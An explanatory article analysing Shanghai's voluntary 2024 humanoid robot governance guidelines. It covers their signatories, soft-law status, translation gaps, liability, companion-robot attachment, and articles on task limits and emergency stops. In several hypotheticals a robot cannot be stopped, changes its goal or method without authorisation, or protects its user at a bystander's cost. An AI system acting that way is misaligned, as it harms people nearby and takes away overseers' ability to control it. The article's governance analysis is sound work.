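# The Shanghai Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines of 2024

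## What the guidelines are, who wrote them and whom they bind

The Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines (人形机器人治理导则) are a voluntary code for people who develop, make, sell and use humanoid robots. Five Shanghai bodies, led by the Shanghai Law Society, published them on 6 July 2024 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. The guidelines have 30 short articles, set no penalties and apply only to organisations that choose to sign them.

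A humanoid robot is a robot with a human-like body, usually two arms and two legs, that runs on AI. Chinese policy often groups humanoids under embodied intelligence, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body. In 2023, the national government's *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*, a guidance paper on developing humanoids, described them as likely to follow the computer, the smartphone and the new-energy vehicle in upending whole industries, and set 2025 as the target for producing them in volume.

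The guidelines do not define a humanoid robot. In October 2023, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市促进智能机器人产业高质量创新发展行动方案（2023-2025 年）* (2023), an action plan for the city's robot makers, had defined the related term "intelligent robot" as a robot that can perceive, recognise and decide, and can work with some autonomy in unstructured or changing surroundings. It is unclear whether the guidelines cover a machine with a human torso on wheels. This matters little for a voluntary code, but a court or regulator that wanted to borrow the articles would first have to define a humanoid robot.

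WAIC is mainly a trade fair and a diplomatic occasion. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024), more than 500 companies exhibited that year, and 18 humanoid robots were on show. The guidelines came out at the conference's Rule of Law Forum. The forum's agenda (2024) lists opening addresses from a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court and a senior member of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's highest prosecution office. The organisers set aside six minutes, shortly before noon, for the Law Society's vice-president Shi Weidong to present the guidelines.

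The guidelines have six chapters, which cover goals, basic principles, innovation, risk management, global governance and supplementary provisions. The drafters wanted to promote the industry as well as restrain it, and the chapter on innovation is the longest, with seven articles on investment, industrial cooperation, standards, patents and talent. The chapter on risk management has six articles.

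### The five signatories

The Shanghai Law Society, the lead drafter, is an association of legal scholars and practitioners. It played a large part in the forum, where its president chaired the opening session. Shi was also deputy director of the city's expert committee on AI ethics and governance.

The innovation centre, whose full name is the National and Local Co-built Humanoid Robotics Innovation Center, is harder to classify. China Daily's *Shanghai robotics innovation center signs training agreements with tech companies* (2025) calls it a national-level public platform, but a company, Humanoid Robots (Shanghai), runs it. *China Electronics News* (2024) reported that the company was founded in December 2023 and received the "national and local" title in May 2024, two months before the guidelines appeared. It also builds robots, including a full-sized humanoid called Qinglong.

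The Shanghai AI Industry Association is a trade association. The city's AI law, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022), calls for such associations to protect their members' interests, strengthen self-regulation and draw up norms for the sector. The law also mentions the fourth signatory, the Shanghai AI Standardization Technical Committee, which works on local technical standards under the guidance of the city's market regulator.

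The fifth is the Shanghai Court Digital Economy Judicial Research and Practice (Jiading) Base. Judging by its name, it is a research arm of the city's courts, based in the suburban district of Jiading.

Much of the English-language press misdescribed the bodies behind the guidelines. OODA Loop's *China's laws of robotics* (2024) credited the text to "five Shanghai-based industry organisations", and Oitzman (2024), in *China proposes guidelines for future humanoid development*, repeated the same description from the South China Morning Post. The phrase fits the trade association and, loosely, the innovation centre, but not the other three bodies, which are a society of lawyers, a standards committee and a court research base. IoT World Today's *Shanghai Publishes First-Ever Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines* lists only four signatories, omitting the innovation centre, the only one of the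 five that builds robots.

The mistake matters because "industry organisations" suggests that robot makers had agreed to limit themselves. At publication, no robot maker had signed apart from the company behind the innovation centre. Most of the humanoids at WAIC came from other firms, including Tesla. Executives from JD, Tencent and Baidu sat on the forum's industry panel that same morning, but none of their companies signed. On the day of release, the guidelines largely reflected what lawyers and standards experts thought robot makers should do.

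### A text open to signature

The justice bureau of Qingpu, a Shanghai district, used an online account to circulate the full text of the WAIC Rule of Law Forum's *人形机器人治理导则* in Chinese and English, and credited the Law Society as its source. Two articles at the end settle the guidelines' legal status. Under Article 29, the forum is responsible for issuing and revising them. Under Article 30, any institution in the world that researches, makes, uses or governs humanoid robots may sign them, and each signatory carries them out voluntarily.

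The English version is less precise than the Chinese on both points. Its Article 29 is unclear about the order of publication and revision. Its Article 30 invites "international organizations" to endorse the text, which could lead start-ups in China or abroad to think they cannot sign, although the Chinese wording does not exclude them.

Under Article 30, organisations both sign and carry out the guidelines voluntarily. A signatory makes a public promise but does not enter a contract that anyone can enforce under the guidelines. The guidelines set no entry test and no procedure for expelling a member. An organisation that wants to join writes to an e-mail address at the foot of the text.

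Lawyers call guidelines like these soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct without legal penalties for breaking them. These are unusual in being open for signature. Chinese reports, including the one in *China Electronics News* and a later piece in Xinmin Weekly (2025), call them the industry's first governance text on humanoid robots issued in this way, a narrower claim than the "first-ever" in foreign headlines.

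Firstpost (2024) went further, with a headline that began "China publishes the first set of regulations", but the guidelines' authors had no power to legislate. Shanghai does have an AI regulation, which the standing committee of the city's legislature adopted on 22 September 2022. It took effect on 1 October and applies to everyone who develops or uses AI in the city. Article 65 requires high-risk AI products to be listed and reviewed for compliance, and Article 67 forbids, among other things, products that endanger a user's personal safety. The guidelines contain no such provisions.

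The 2022 regulation, China's first provincial-level law on AI, is still related to the guidelines. It requires the city to have an expert committee on AI ethics to lead the work on ethical guidelines, and it directs city departments to encourage industry bodies to write standards for testing robot safety. So the city's lawmakers had already provided for texts like the 2024 guidelines. Shanghai had also produced several before them: an initiative on AI and the future rule of law, a statement on the responsibilities of young people in the age of AI, and a set of guidelines on AI safety and the rule of law. None of this gives the 2024 guidelines legal force. The ethics committee did not sign them as a body, although its deputy director presented them.

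The guidelines are not a technical standard either. A standard gives engineers a specification, test or classification to check a machine against. Article 13 of the guidelines calls for a unified system of standards for humanoids but does not provide any part of it. Oitzman pointed out that in July 2024 there was no official safety standard for humanoid design anywhere, so each customer had to do its own risk assessment before putting a humanoid to work. The innovation centre later issued two classification standards, one for grading humanoid robots and one for grading the intelligence of embodied AI, as Li reported for the Shanghai news site Shine.

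The guidelines are also easy to confuse with the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which came out of the same conference and is dated 4 July, two days before the guidelines. The declaration is a diplomatic statement about AI in general. It backs the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance, calls for a stronger voice for developing countries, and does not mention robots. One line is relevant to the guidelines because it encourages "more timely and agile self-discipline norms for the industry" alongside each country's own laws.

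### Why the drafters chose soft law

According to a summary in *China Electronics News*, Shi explained at the release that the Law Society would keep the text open for professional bodies to co-sign, continue improving it, and regularly publish updates on that work. This was meant to create a standing arrangement for developing rules jointly. The experience would also help prepare standardised legal documents, so on this view the guidelines are a first draft of more binding rules.

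The guidelines contain no penalties or audits, and no article obliges a signatory to report on its own conduct, which invites the objection that they change nothing. Article 26 calls for a regular public report on the safety of humanoid robots worldwide but does not say who should write it.

Shen Kui, a law professor at Peking University, has collected the evidence for this objection. In *论软法的实施机制* (2024), a study of how soft law takes effect, he writes that AI ethics codes have an "effectiveness deficit", meaning that much effort goes into writing them and little comes of it. He cites the European research group AlgorithmWatch, which by 2020 had counted more than 160 such codes and found that only 10 had any mechanism for putting them into practice. He also cites an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers told one group to use the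 ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional body, and did not show it to the other. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups' answers to eleven multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions at work.

The experiment does not fully support the objection, because it tested only whether reading a code changes what individuals say they would do. It did not test whether a company behaves differently after publicly signing a code that customers or staff can hold it to. The AlgorithmWatch count is more damaging to the guidelines, because they would fall into its unfavorable category.

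Shen still sees some value in soft law. Legislation follows formal procedures and tends to lag behind the technology, while a voluntary text is quick to write and change. Different groups can also try out different rules before a legislature settles on one. Zeng, Liang and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, likewise credit soft law on AI with flexibility and room for experiment, but they fault its weak binding force and unsupervised execution and want hard law to support it.

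According to Shen, a voluntary code's success depends on whether something outside the text rewards compliance or penalizes breaches. Independent bodies can certify products that meet a code, and public buyers can make compliance a condition of purchase. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise on AI ethics as a deceptive practice, which turns a voluntary commitment into a legal risk. Codes also work better when they ask engineers for something specific. Shen's best example of success is a standard data sheet describing what a training dataset contains and how its makers collected it, which Microsoft, Google and IBM began to try out internally.

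Most of the guidelines are far less specific than that. Article 22, which requires developers to build in a way to halt a robot, probably comes closest. Shanghai also had at least one outside incentive it could have used. Under Article 46 of the 2022 AI regulation, government departments and state-owned firms are to take the lead in buying "safe and reliable" AI products. But signing the guidelines earns a company no certificate and no preference in public tenders. Shi's third reason, preparation for later law, is therefore the strongest of the three, since it can hold even if few companies ever sign.

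### A robot that nobody can stop

Suppose a signatory develops and sells a household humanoid with no stop function. The robot keeps pushing against a door with a person behind it, the owner cannot stop it, and the developer cannot stop it remotely.

The signatory has departed from Article 22, but the guidelines do not entitle the buyer to a refund or compensation. No signatory can order a recall, and the forum can amend the text but cannot punish anyone under it. If somebody notices the departure, other signatories may complain in public and the company may lose some reputation.

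If the signatory only sells a robot that another firm developed, it is doubtful whether there is even a breach, because Article 22 addresses developers. Article 17 covers sellers, but it has developers, makers, sellers and users each bear their duties according to law, so a seller's duties depend on ordinary law.

Ordinary law applies equally to companies that never signed. Article 67 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress regulation forbids providing products that endanger a user's personal safety or property. The article does not mention stop functions, so an authority would have to show that the lack of one put the user in danger. The regulation sets no fine of its own, so any penalty has to come from other legislation. If a robot without a stop function injures someone, a claim for compensation would rest on national product-liability law and depend on whether the missing function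 made the robot defective.

A claimant in such a case might still cite Article 22 of the guidelines as evidence of what careful developers considered normal in 2024, and a court research base is among the signatories. But no rule requires a judge to give that argument any weight.

Several companies are usually involved in one robot, and the harder question may be which of them should pay. Chen, Yuan and Li (2026), in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）*, a compliance paper from the law firm Han Kun, recommend allocating responsibility according to actual control: who chose the model, who set the permissions for the robot's movements, who can update or stop it remotely, and who holds the records of what it did. Nobody can stop the household robot remotely, so a lawyer following their approach would probably turn to whoever decided to ship it that way, whether or not the company had signed the guidelines.

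## Safety, dignity and responsibility in the text

The guidelines' ethical articles cover safety, dignity, freedom, privacy, emotional dependence and the duties of people who build, sell and use robots. Most are one sentence long, and few specify who must act. The Chinese and English versions in the published text differ in places, so the table follows the Chinese.

| Article | What it asks for | Wording | Who has to act |
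|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Design and use in line with human ethics; timely ethical norms for robots to obey | "ensure" | Not stated |
| 3 | No threat to human safety; protection of dignity and safety | "ensure" | Not stated |
| 4 | Human-robot symbiosis | "advocate" | Not stated |
| 5 | Technology that serves human well-being; no misuse | Instruction | Not stated |
| 6 | Design and manufacture that follow human values and do not harm life, dignity or freedom | "should", "must not" | Designers and makers, by implication |
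| 8 | Social responsibility, sustainability, inclusive development | "should" | Not stated |
| 9 | Obedience to the law; safety warnings and emergency response; monitoring of misuse | "should" | Not stated |
| 17 | Duties according to law | Plain statement | Developers, makers, sellers, users |
| 17 | Bodies for ethics research and compliance review | "encourage" | Not stated |
| 18 | Training and reasonable use; no illegal, dangerous or unethical use | "should", "must not" | Users |
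| 20 | Privacy and data protection | "should" | Designers, makers and operators, by implication |
| 21 | A warning and response system against illegal use by makers or users | Instruction | Not stated |
| 25 | Safety assessment and certification, regular checks in use, recycling at the end | Instruction | Not stated |
| 27 | User education, partly to avoid inappropriate emotional dependence | Instruction | Not stated |

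Only Articles 6, 18 and 19 contain the words "must not", and Article 19 concerns a robot's tasks. The Chinese word translated as "should" (应当) is stronger than the English word, since Chinese statutes normally use it for binding duties. Articles 21, 25 and 27 are harder to apply because each opens with a verb such as "build" or "establish" and has no subject, so a signatory cannot tell whether it, the government or the industry as a whole is meant to do the job.

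Article 18 has the opposite problem. It names users clearly, but only institutions can sign. A care home or a hotel could sign and train its staff, but a family with a robot at home could not sign. The article would be more useful if it required sellers to offer training.

Some of the translation slips are minor. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, and the English Article 3 uses "security" and then "safety" for it. Article 21 covers illegal use in Chinese but "unauthorized use" in English, which could include a teenager borrowing a parent's robot without asking. The slip in Article 6 is more serious because the English wording creates a much broader duty. Designers and makers must not harm human life, dignity or freedom in the Chinese version, but should ensure the "preservation" of all three in the English.

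Article 4 sounds the most philosophical of the articles and sets no specific requirements. Its sentence on symbiosis describes people and robots developing together and robots serving human society better, so it evidently does not propose a partnership of equals.

The articles on safety checks and privacy depend on rules outside the guidelines. Article 25 calls for certification, which requires a standard to test against. In March 2026, an interviewee in China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026) still described safety standards as the most pressing need. On 2 December, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including standards for mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design. Wiedza o Chinach's *Chiny chcą chronić ludzi przed emocjonalnym uzależnieniem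 od robotów* (2026), a Polish report on the plans, gives 18 months for drafting each standard, so they are unlikely to be ready before mid-2028.

Under Article 20, signatories are likewise to follow existing data law. A household humanoid must sense its surroundings almost constantly, including in bedrooms and bathrooms, and the article does not specify what the robot may record there. The planned standard on ethical design is more specific. According to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), it would require automatic protection in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data, deletion after a set time and irreversible destruction of the data when an owner scraps the robot.

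### A care robot at the door

Suppose a care home uses a humanoid to watch over a patient with dementia. At night the patient tries to leave, and the robot blocks the doorway to keep him from wandering into traffic. This protects his safety but restricts his freedom, and both are values in the guidelines.

Article 3 supports blocking the door, because it calls for effective protection of human safety. Article 6 is less clear, because its Chinese and English wordings differ. Under the Chinese wording, a maker could argue for letting the patient out, since a robot that steps aside has not itself harmed his life, while a robot that blocks him has interfered with his freedom. The English wording also gives the maker a duty to preserve life, which is a reason to keep him in, but neither version ranks life, dignity and freedom.

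Dignity does not settle the matter either, because the guidelines do not define it and both sides can appeal to it. It might be undignified for a machine to confine an old man, but it is also undignified for him to be lost on a road in his pyjamas.

A more useful rule would set out a procedure. The robot could call a nurse, talk to the patient or walk with him, and block the door only if gentler measures failed and a responsible person had approved this in advance. The home would also have to make sure that the robot moved aside in a fire. The guidelines don't prevent a signatory from adopting such a rule, and the ethics bodies that Article 17 encourages would be well suited to write it. But a signatory could ship a robot without these safeguards and still claim to have followed Article 3.

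### A companion robot and a lonely user

Article 27 is the only article that mentions emotional dependence, and its remedy is user education. If a widower talks to his companion robot every evening and gradually stops calling his friends, the article places no duty on the company that chose the robot's voice and designed the robot to remember personal details and ask him to stay a little longer.

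The word "inappropriate" in Article 27 implies that some dependence is acceptable, and it probably has to be. Liu, Dong and Li (2024) review research on emotional relationships between people and social robots in *机器人并不“冰冷”*, and expect these robots to become an important supplement where people lack family, friends or pets and care workers are scarce. The widower would get little help from a robot he never grew fond of. The guidelines contain no test for when fondness becomes a problem, but two obvious questions are whether he could stop using the robot and whether its maker designed it to make stopping hard.

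The 2026 national ethics guidelines, issued by China's Ministry of Science and Technology on 30 November, come much closer to such a test. Their full title is the Ethical Guidelines for Intelligent Robot Research and Development, and the AI ethics subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee wrote them. They too are advisory: People's Daily's *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引* (2026) describes them as a reference for research institutions and researchers. They have five principles:

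- put people first and improve their well-being
- keep robots safe and controllable, under human oversight
- protect privacy and collect only the data a robot needs
- be fair and inclusive
- take responsibility, and make failures traceable

The clauses under these principles cover design, which Article 27 does not. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that robots must carry a prominent marker of what they are and must not imitate human identity in a way that could mislead people. Xinhua's longer Chinese report adds that developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities should carry out a separate risk assessment and build in protection against over-reliance and manipulation. Developers of robots meant for emotional interaction or long-term company should assess how attached users may become and how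 hard it may be to leave, and provide a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise these robots for longer use or stronger attachment.

The last of these clauses is the most useful for the widower. An auditor can check which measures a company trained its system to maximise, and time spent with the robot is an obvious one to look for. But the clause leaves a gap, because a company could optimise for user satisfaction and produce the same attachment. The identity marker would do little for the widower, who knows that he is talking to a robot, but it helps strangers more. In Liu Yin's *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026), a report for Science and Technology Daily, the researcher Gao Xuesong argues that people can decide how to deal with a robot only once they know it is one.

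The national guidelines are also relevant to the care home. Li Tao, of Nankai University, explains in the same report that "people first" means human safety takes priority over technical efficiency when the two conflict. This does not resolve the case of the patient at the door, where safety conflicts with freedom. But the developer would at least have to study the risks to people like him before the robot reached a ward.

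The planned standard on ethical design would turn some of this into binding law for humanoids. Experts and regulators had already called for clearer limits on companion robots that summer, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) highlights the proposed limit on "excessive emotional companionship". According to Xinhua, the plan would ban inducing emotional dependence and require a continuing reminder that the user is dealing with a robot, the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, and a single button to switch off the robot's emotional mode. Stan's *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (2026) reports that the ministry regards "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" as a threat to dignity, which is a more definite idea of dignity than anything in the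 2024 text.

The button may be the weakest of these measures. A man who depends on his robot is unlikely to press it, and someone will have to decide whether his daughter may press it for him. If she does, he could suddenly lose his main source of company.

In Xinmin Weekly, Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University in Shanghai, rejects what he calls the "complete tool" view of humanoids and wants people to regard a humanoid as a "potential other". He would set firm limits on how humanoids interact with people and how much room they have for rights of their own. He would also build in some fixed values, but otherwise leave them space to learn without supervision. He warns that robots could displace family members, harm relationships and manipulate their users' decisions. Yet he also thinks that a robot caring for older people should feel close to human skin and show empathy.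 Those features would make people more likely to become attached to it.

Article 27 treats deep attachment to a robot as a mistake that education could correct, which seems right if a robot is only a tool. If it might be an "other", attachment could sometimes be a reasonable response. Yang gives no way to tell when a robot has become more than a potential other, so his view is a weak basis for rules today. But it does show that the word "inappropriate" in Article 27 depends on an assumption about what robots are.

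### Who pays for an accident

If the patient tries to push past the robot, falls and breaks a hip, Article 17 names four parties but leaves the division of liability among them to existing law, which predates this kind of accident.

Legal scholarship on humanoid accidents in China separates human fault from faults in the robot's algorithms. Human fault can be deliberate or negligent. A nurse who set the robot to block every patient, without checking which were frail, might be negligent, and a court could handle that in the ordinary way. A court can also treat a conventional software defect, such as a warning that fails to sound, much like a faulty part.

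Machine learning makes responsibility harder to assign. A robot may misjudge a patient's balance because of patterns it learned in training, and even its developers may be unable to explain the error. Or it may work as designed and calculate that a fall indoors is less dangerous than a busy road. Some scholars call this an "intentional" algorithmic act, although the robot has no intentions in the human sense. A robot might also protect its user even if this harms a bystander, and makers have a commercial reason to prefer that because the user is the customer. The hardest cases mix human and algorithmic fault, for example when a nurse gives a vague order and the robot carries it out badly.

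Much then depends on evidence, but the manufacturer usually holds the records and may not want to share them. One proposal is to fit each humanoid with an event data recorder, like an aircraft's black box, to log its speed and position, the state of its safety systems, and commands from both the user and the algorithm. Manufacturers would also file information about their algorithms with a regulator in advance, and independent testers would examine the robot after an accident. The guidelines require none of this, though a signatory could treat a recorder as part of the safety management in Article 25. The state has since taken up part of the idea. Wiedza o Chinach reports that the nine planned standards include one on data recording, and that each robot would have an identifier that nobody can alter, to help establish responsibility.

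The case for holding the manufacturer liable comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. Users can switch a humanoid on and off and change some settings, but they know little about how it works. Owners cannot control its design, and many would not buy one if they carried all the risk. Manufacturers know the most about the robot, can change the design or leave out a risky algorithm, and can spread the cost of accidents through prices and insurance.

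This argument is convincing for a household robot but weaker for the care home, which decides where the robot stands at night and could have prevented the fall just as cheaply with another nurse or a different setting. Manufacturers would therefore need a right to recover money from a careless operator.

Supporters of this approach do not necessarily want manufacturers to pay for every accident. In one version, a manufacturer would not be liable if a reasonable person controlling the robot would also have failed to avoid the accident. This protects innovation but brings back some of the difficulty the approach was meant to remove, because a test that depends on facts the victim cannot afford to establish will still favour the manufacturer. The test would work much better if the robot had a recorder and the manufacturer lost the case whenever it withheld the data.

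The 2026 national ethics guidelines do not divide liability among humans either, though they rule out blaming the robot. In Liu Yin's report, Li explains that the guidelines treat humans as ultimately responsible and call for records throughout development.

### Whether humanoids need their own rules

The 2024 guidelines assume that humanoids should have their own code. The argument is that a human form encourages attachment, humanoids work in spaces built for people, and existing rules don't cover the resulting risks. Critics can reply that a robot's function and autonomy matter more than its shape.

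People become attached to humanoids, and makers have reasons to encourage it. Yang argues that a suitably human shape makes robots easier to accept. But people can also become attached to software that has no body. *我们还是理性人吗？* (2026), a Fudan University report on American AI companions by a team led by Xin Yanyan, describes growing emotional dependence on such software, manipulation by it, and extreme cases including the suicides of underage users. *The phenomenon of attachment to ‘social’ robots* (2024), an opinion from the Ethics Committee of the CNRS, France's national research centre, groups robots by their social role. That seems a better category for this risk than human shape, because a soft robotic seal could become the centre of a lonely person's life, while a humanoid that carries boxes in a warehouse may worry nobody.

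The point about human spaces is stronger. A humanoid can use stairs, door handles and kitchen tools, so it will often be near people with no training, and a two-legged machine can fall on them. But Wang Zhongyuan, head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told China Electronics News (2025) that embodied intelligence can run in a robotic arm or in a four-legged, six-legged, wheeled or humanoid robot. Several of these could share a home with people. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee behind the national guidelines, sees the danger in autonomous decisions by a machine that can act irreversibly in the physical world. In Liu Yin's report, he points out that a software error can sometimes be undone, but a robot's movement may not be. His argument applies equally to a humanoid and a wheeled robot with strong arms.

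A review in Lingnan University's research repository argues that current law and technical norms are no longer adequate for the risks humanoids pose to responsibility, privacy and emotional life. That claim was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now, although China's 2021 ethical norms for AI already applied, in general terms, to everyone who developed, supplied or used AI in any form. In July 2026, China introduced rules on human-like AI services, which Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, links to concern about emotional dependence and manipulation, especially among minors and older adults.

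Human shape is therefore a good reason for separate standards on falling, balance and mechanical strength, but a poor one for separate rules on dignity or attachment. The national ethics guidelines avoid this problem by covering intelligent robots of any form. They also define their central term, which the 2024 text does not. The planned standard on ethical design is again limited to humanoid robots. Unless its drafters widen its scope, a company could sell the widower a talking robotic dog without a button to switch off its emotional mode.

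## Human control: set tasks and the power to stop a robot

The guidelines address human control in Article 7, which concerns understanding a robot's decisions, Article 19, which concerns keeping the robot to its task, and Article 22, which concerns stopping it. A developer can achieve one of these without the others. For example, an engineer can stop a robot without understanding its decisions, and a fully transparent robot can still cause damage if it has no stop function.

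The Chinese text of Article 7 calls for continuous improvement in the transparency and explainability of the AI models in humanoids, to "promote" decisions and behaviour that people can understand and effectively control. The English version uses "ensure" instead, but nobody can yet ensure this for a large neural network. Such a network turns camera images and joint readings into motor commands using a vast number of numerical weights, and an engineer who inspects the weights will not find the reason the robot reached for the left cup. Neither version sets a minimum level of explainability, and under the Chinese wording a developer only has to make the next model somewhat easier to explain than the last.

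Understanding a robot's model still helps people stop the robot, because somebody has to notice that a stop is needed. The risk-warning program in Article 22 has to detect a dangerous or unlawful act early enough for a stop to help, which is hard if nobody can tell from the model what the robot will do next.

### What counts as changing the method

Under Article 19, humanoids are to follow preset rules and programs when carrying out tasks, and must not change the goal or the method without authorisation. This suits a traditional factory arm, which moves through a programmed list of positions in the same order every time. In *具身智能体数据隐私风险的合作治理* (2025), Li Zhi and Chen Yingying, of Shanghai University's law school, describe automation in almost the same terms, as the standardised repetition of mechanical actions by a preset program. They contrast it with embodied agents, which decide for themselves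 how to act.

Many newer humanoids are of the latter kind. Their developers train a neural network, called a policy, on recordings of people doing a task or on many simulated attempts. The policy takes in the latest images and joint positions, and often an instruction in words, and produces a short stretch of movement. It repeats this many times a second with new readings. Nobody programs these movements in advance, and the same instruction can lead to a different motion if, for example, a cup is in a different place.

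It is therefore unclear what "method" means for such a robot. For example, a hotel humanoid delivering towels might find a cleaning trolley blocking the corridor. It could wait, squeeze past, push the trolley aside or go round by the staff stairs.

On a strict reading of Article 19, the method includes the route and the way the robot moves, so the robot would have to stop and ask before changing either. Staff could predict what it would do, and after an accident an investigator could easily check whether it had departed from the plan. But robots that run on learned policies work out their movements as they go, even in an empty corridor, so hardly any of them could comply. The industry ministry's draft plan for humanoid standards, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), defines humanoids partly by their ability to "autonomously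 perform complex tasks". The strict reading would therefore prohibit much of what the ministry thinks humanoids are for.

On a lenient reading, the method means the limits people have set on where the robot may go, how fast, with how much force, and what it may move. The robot can find its own way within those limits. It could squeeze past the trolley, but it could push the trolley only if the hotel allowed it to move objects, and it could use the stairs only if somebody had approved them.

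The lenient reading is more plausible because the text's longest chapter is about promoting the industry. But under that reading, Article 19 is only as strong as the limits, and no article requires anyone to write them down. If a hotel sets very few limits, its robot might almost never break the rule.

Goals can be unclear too. If a robot told to tidy a desk throws away a bundle of old letters, it may have changed the goal or misunderstood it. Article 19 also does not specify who can authorise a change. A developer's overnight update could alter how every robot in a fleet moves, and the owners might not find out until they saw the difference.

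### Who holds the switch

Article 22 requires developers to provide a risk-warning program and a background interrupt program. In the Chinese text, the interrupt applies only when a humanoid is breaking, or may break, the law or ethical norms and the user also cannot control the situation. The English version joins these two conditions with "or", so either one is enough.

| Situation | Chinese wording | English wording |
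|---|---|---|
| The user has lost control and a breach is likely | Interrupt applies | Interrupt applies |
| The user has lost control but no breach is in prospect | Does not apply | Applies |
| The user is in control but a breach is possible | Does not apply | Applies |

The last row matters most to owners. Under the English wording, a company could stop a robot if it thinks the robot might breach an ethical standard, even when the owner has full control of it. The narrower Chinese wording gives owners more protection.

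The Chinese text is also ambiguous about who can interrupt the robot. The program is meant to achieve "其" interrupt control over the robot, and this pronoun can mean "its" or "their". The natural reading is that the developer has control, because the developer is the subject of the sentence and "background" (后台) usually refers to the provider's side of a software system. The pronoun could also refer to the user, in which case the program should give the user back the power to interrupt, but this reading is strained.

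No article of the guidelines appears to require a stop button that the user can reach. This is surprising because China's 2021 ethical norms for AI had already given people the right to halt an AI system at any time.

Article 22 does not state who judges whether a breach is happening. This is easy to judge if a robot is hitting someone. It is harder if the breach is ethical, because the guidelines don't list any ethical breaches, and a program or a company employee would have to decide. An employee could hardly do so without seeing what the robot sees, possibly in somebody's bedroom. Closer supervision under Article 22 may therefore make it harder for a developer to meet its privacy duties under Article 20.

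Even the meaning of "developer" is uncertain. Chen, Yuan and Li describe a typical product as made jointly by a robot maker, a model company, a cloud platform and suppliers of chips and sensors, with integrators and dealers in between. They warn that human controls can fail because of a third party's interface, a model update or the customer's own settings. If the model runs in the cloud, the platform may be able to shut the model off, but perhaps only the robot maker can make the robot kneel.

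The article also sets no response time. If an employee takes ten seconds to read an alert and react, a robot walking at one metre per second will have covered ten metres. A remote stop operated by a person could therefore help with a household robot that keeps pushing against a door, but it would be almost useless against a sudden swing of an arm.

Article 22 also does not require developers to test the interrupt, secure remote access to it, or log who used it and why. The planned national standard on data recording would be the obvious place to require a log of every interruption.

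### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A robotic arm bolted to the floor is fairly simple to stop. An operator cuts the power, brakes clamp the joints, and the arm stays roughly where it was. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls when it loses power.

The energy released in a fall is the robot's mass times the acceleration of gravity times the drop in its centre of mass. For a 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 m:

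60 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 470 joules

A 24 kg sack dropped from two metres releases about the same amount of energy. A person underneath would absorb only part of it, because the floor and the robot's body would take a share. But the upper parts of a toppling robot move fast. If it fell like a stiff, uniform pole 1.6 m tall, its head would reach the floor at nearly 7 metres per second, or about 25 km/h. If its knees gave way, it would probably land more slowly.

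This problem affects robots already on sale. *灵犀X2 旗舰版用户使用指南*, the manual for a humanoid from the Shanghai company Agibot, warns that the emergency stop on the remote control makes every joint go slack and the robot collapse. It tells users to keep the robot in a protective frame and to use the emergency stop only in an emergency. A frame is practical in a laboratory, but a family could not use one with a robot meant to do chores around the house, such as carrying laundry.

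Safety engineers distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and a controlled stop, in which the motors stay powered while they bring the machine to rest. The machine may then switch off or stay powered. A humanoid has to sit or kneel before it can switch off safely. If it stops on its feet, its motors must stay on to keep it balanced.

Digit 5, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, shows how this can work. According to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), it watches for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. Its sensors and onboard chip trigger these responses, so it does not have to wait for somebody at the company to notice.

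A controlled stop, however, relies on the sensors, software and motors that may have caused the emergency. A robot with a failed ankle motor may be unable to kneel, and one with faulty balance software may fall while trying. Designers therefore still need a way to cut power as a last resort, even though this makes the robot fall. Article 22 treats interruption as a single act and does not address the choice between a controlled stop and cutting power.

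International standards are only beginning to do so. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when still. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. As of June 2026, it was a committee draft, an early text on which the committee was still consulting. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* and gives a three-year timeline, which points to mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

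Even when finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it will not cover homes. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for robots outside industry. A factory humanoid may therefore have a dedicated balance standard well before a care robot does, although factory workers are far more likely than people in a care home to have had safety training.

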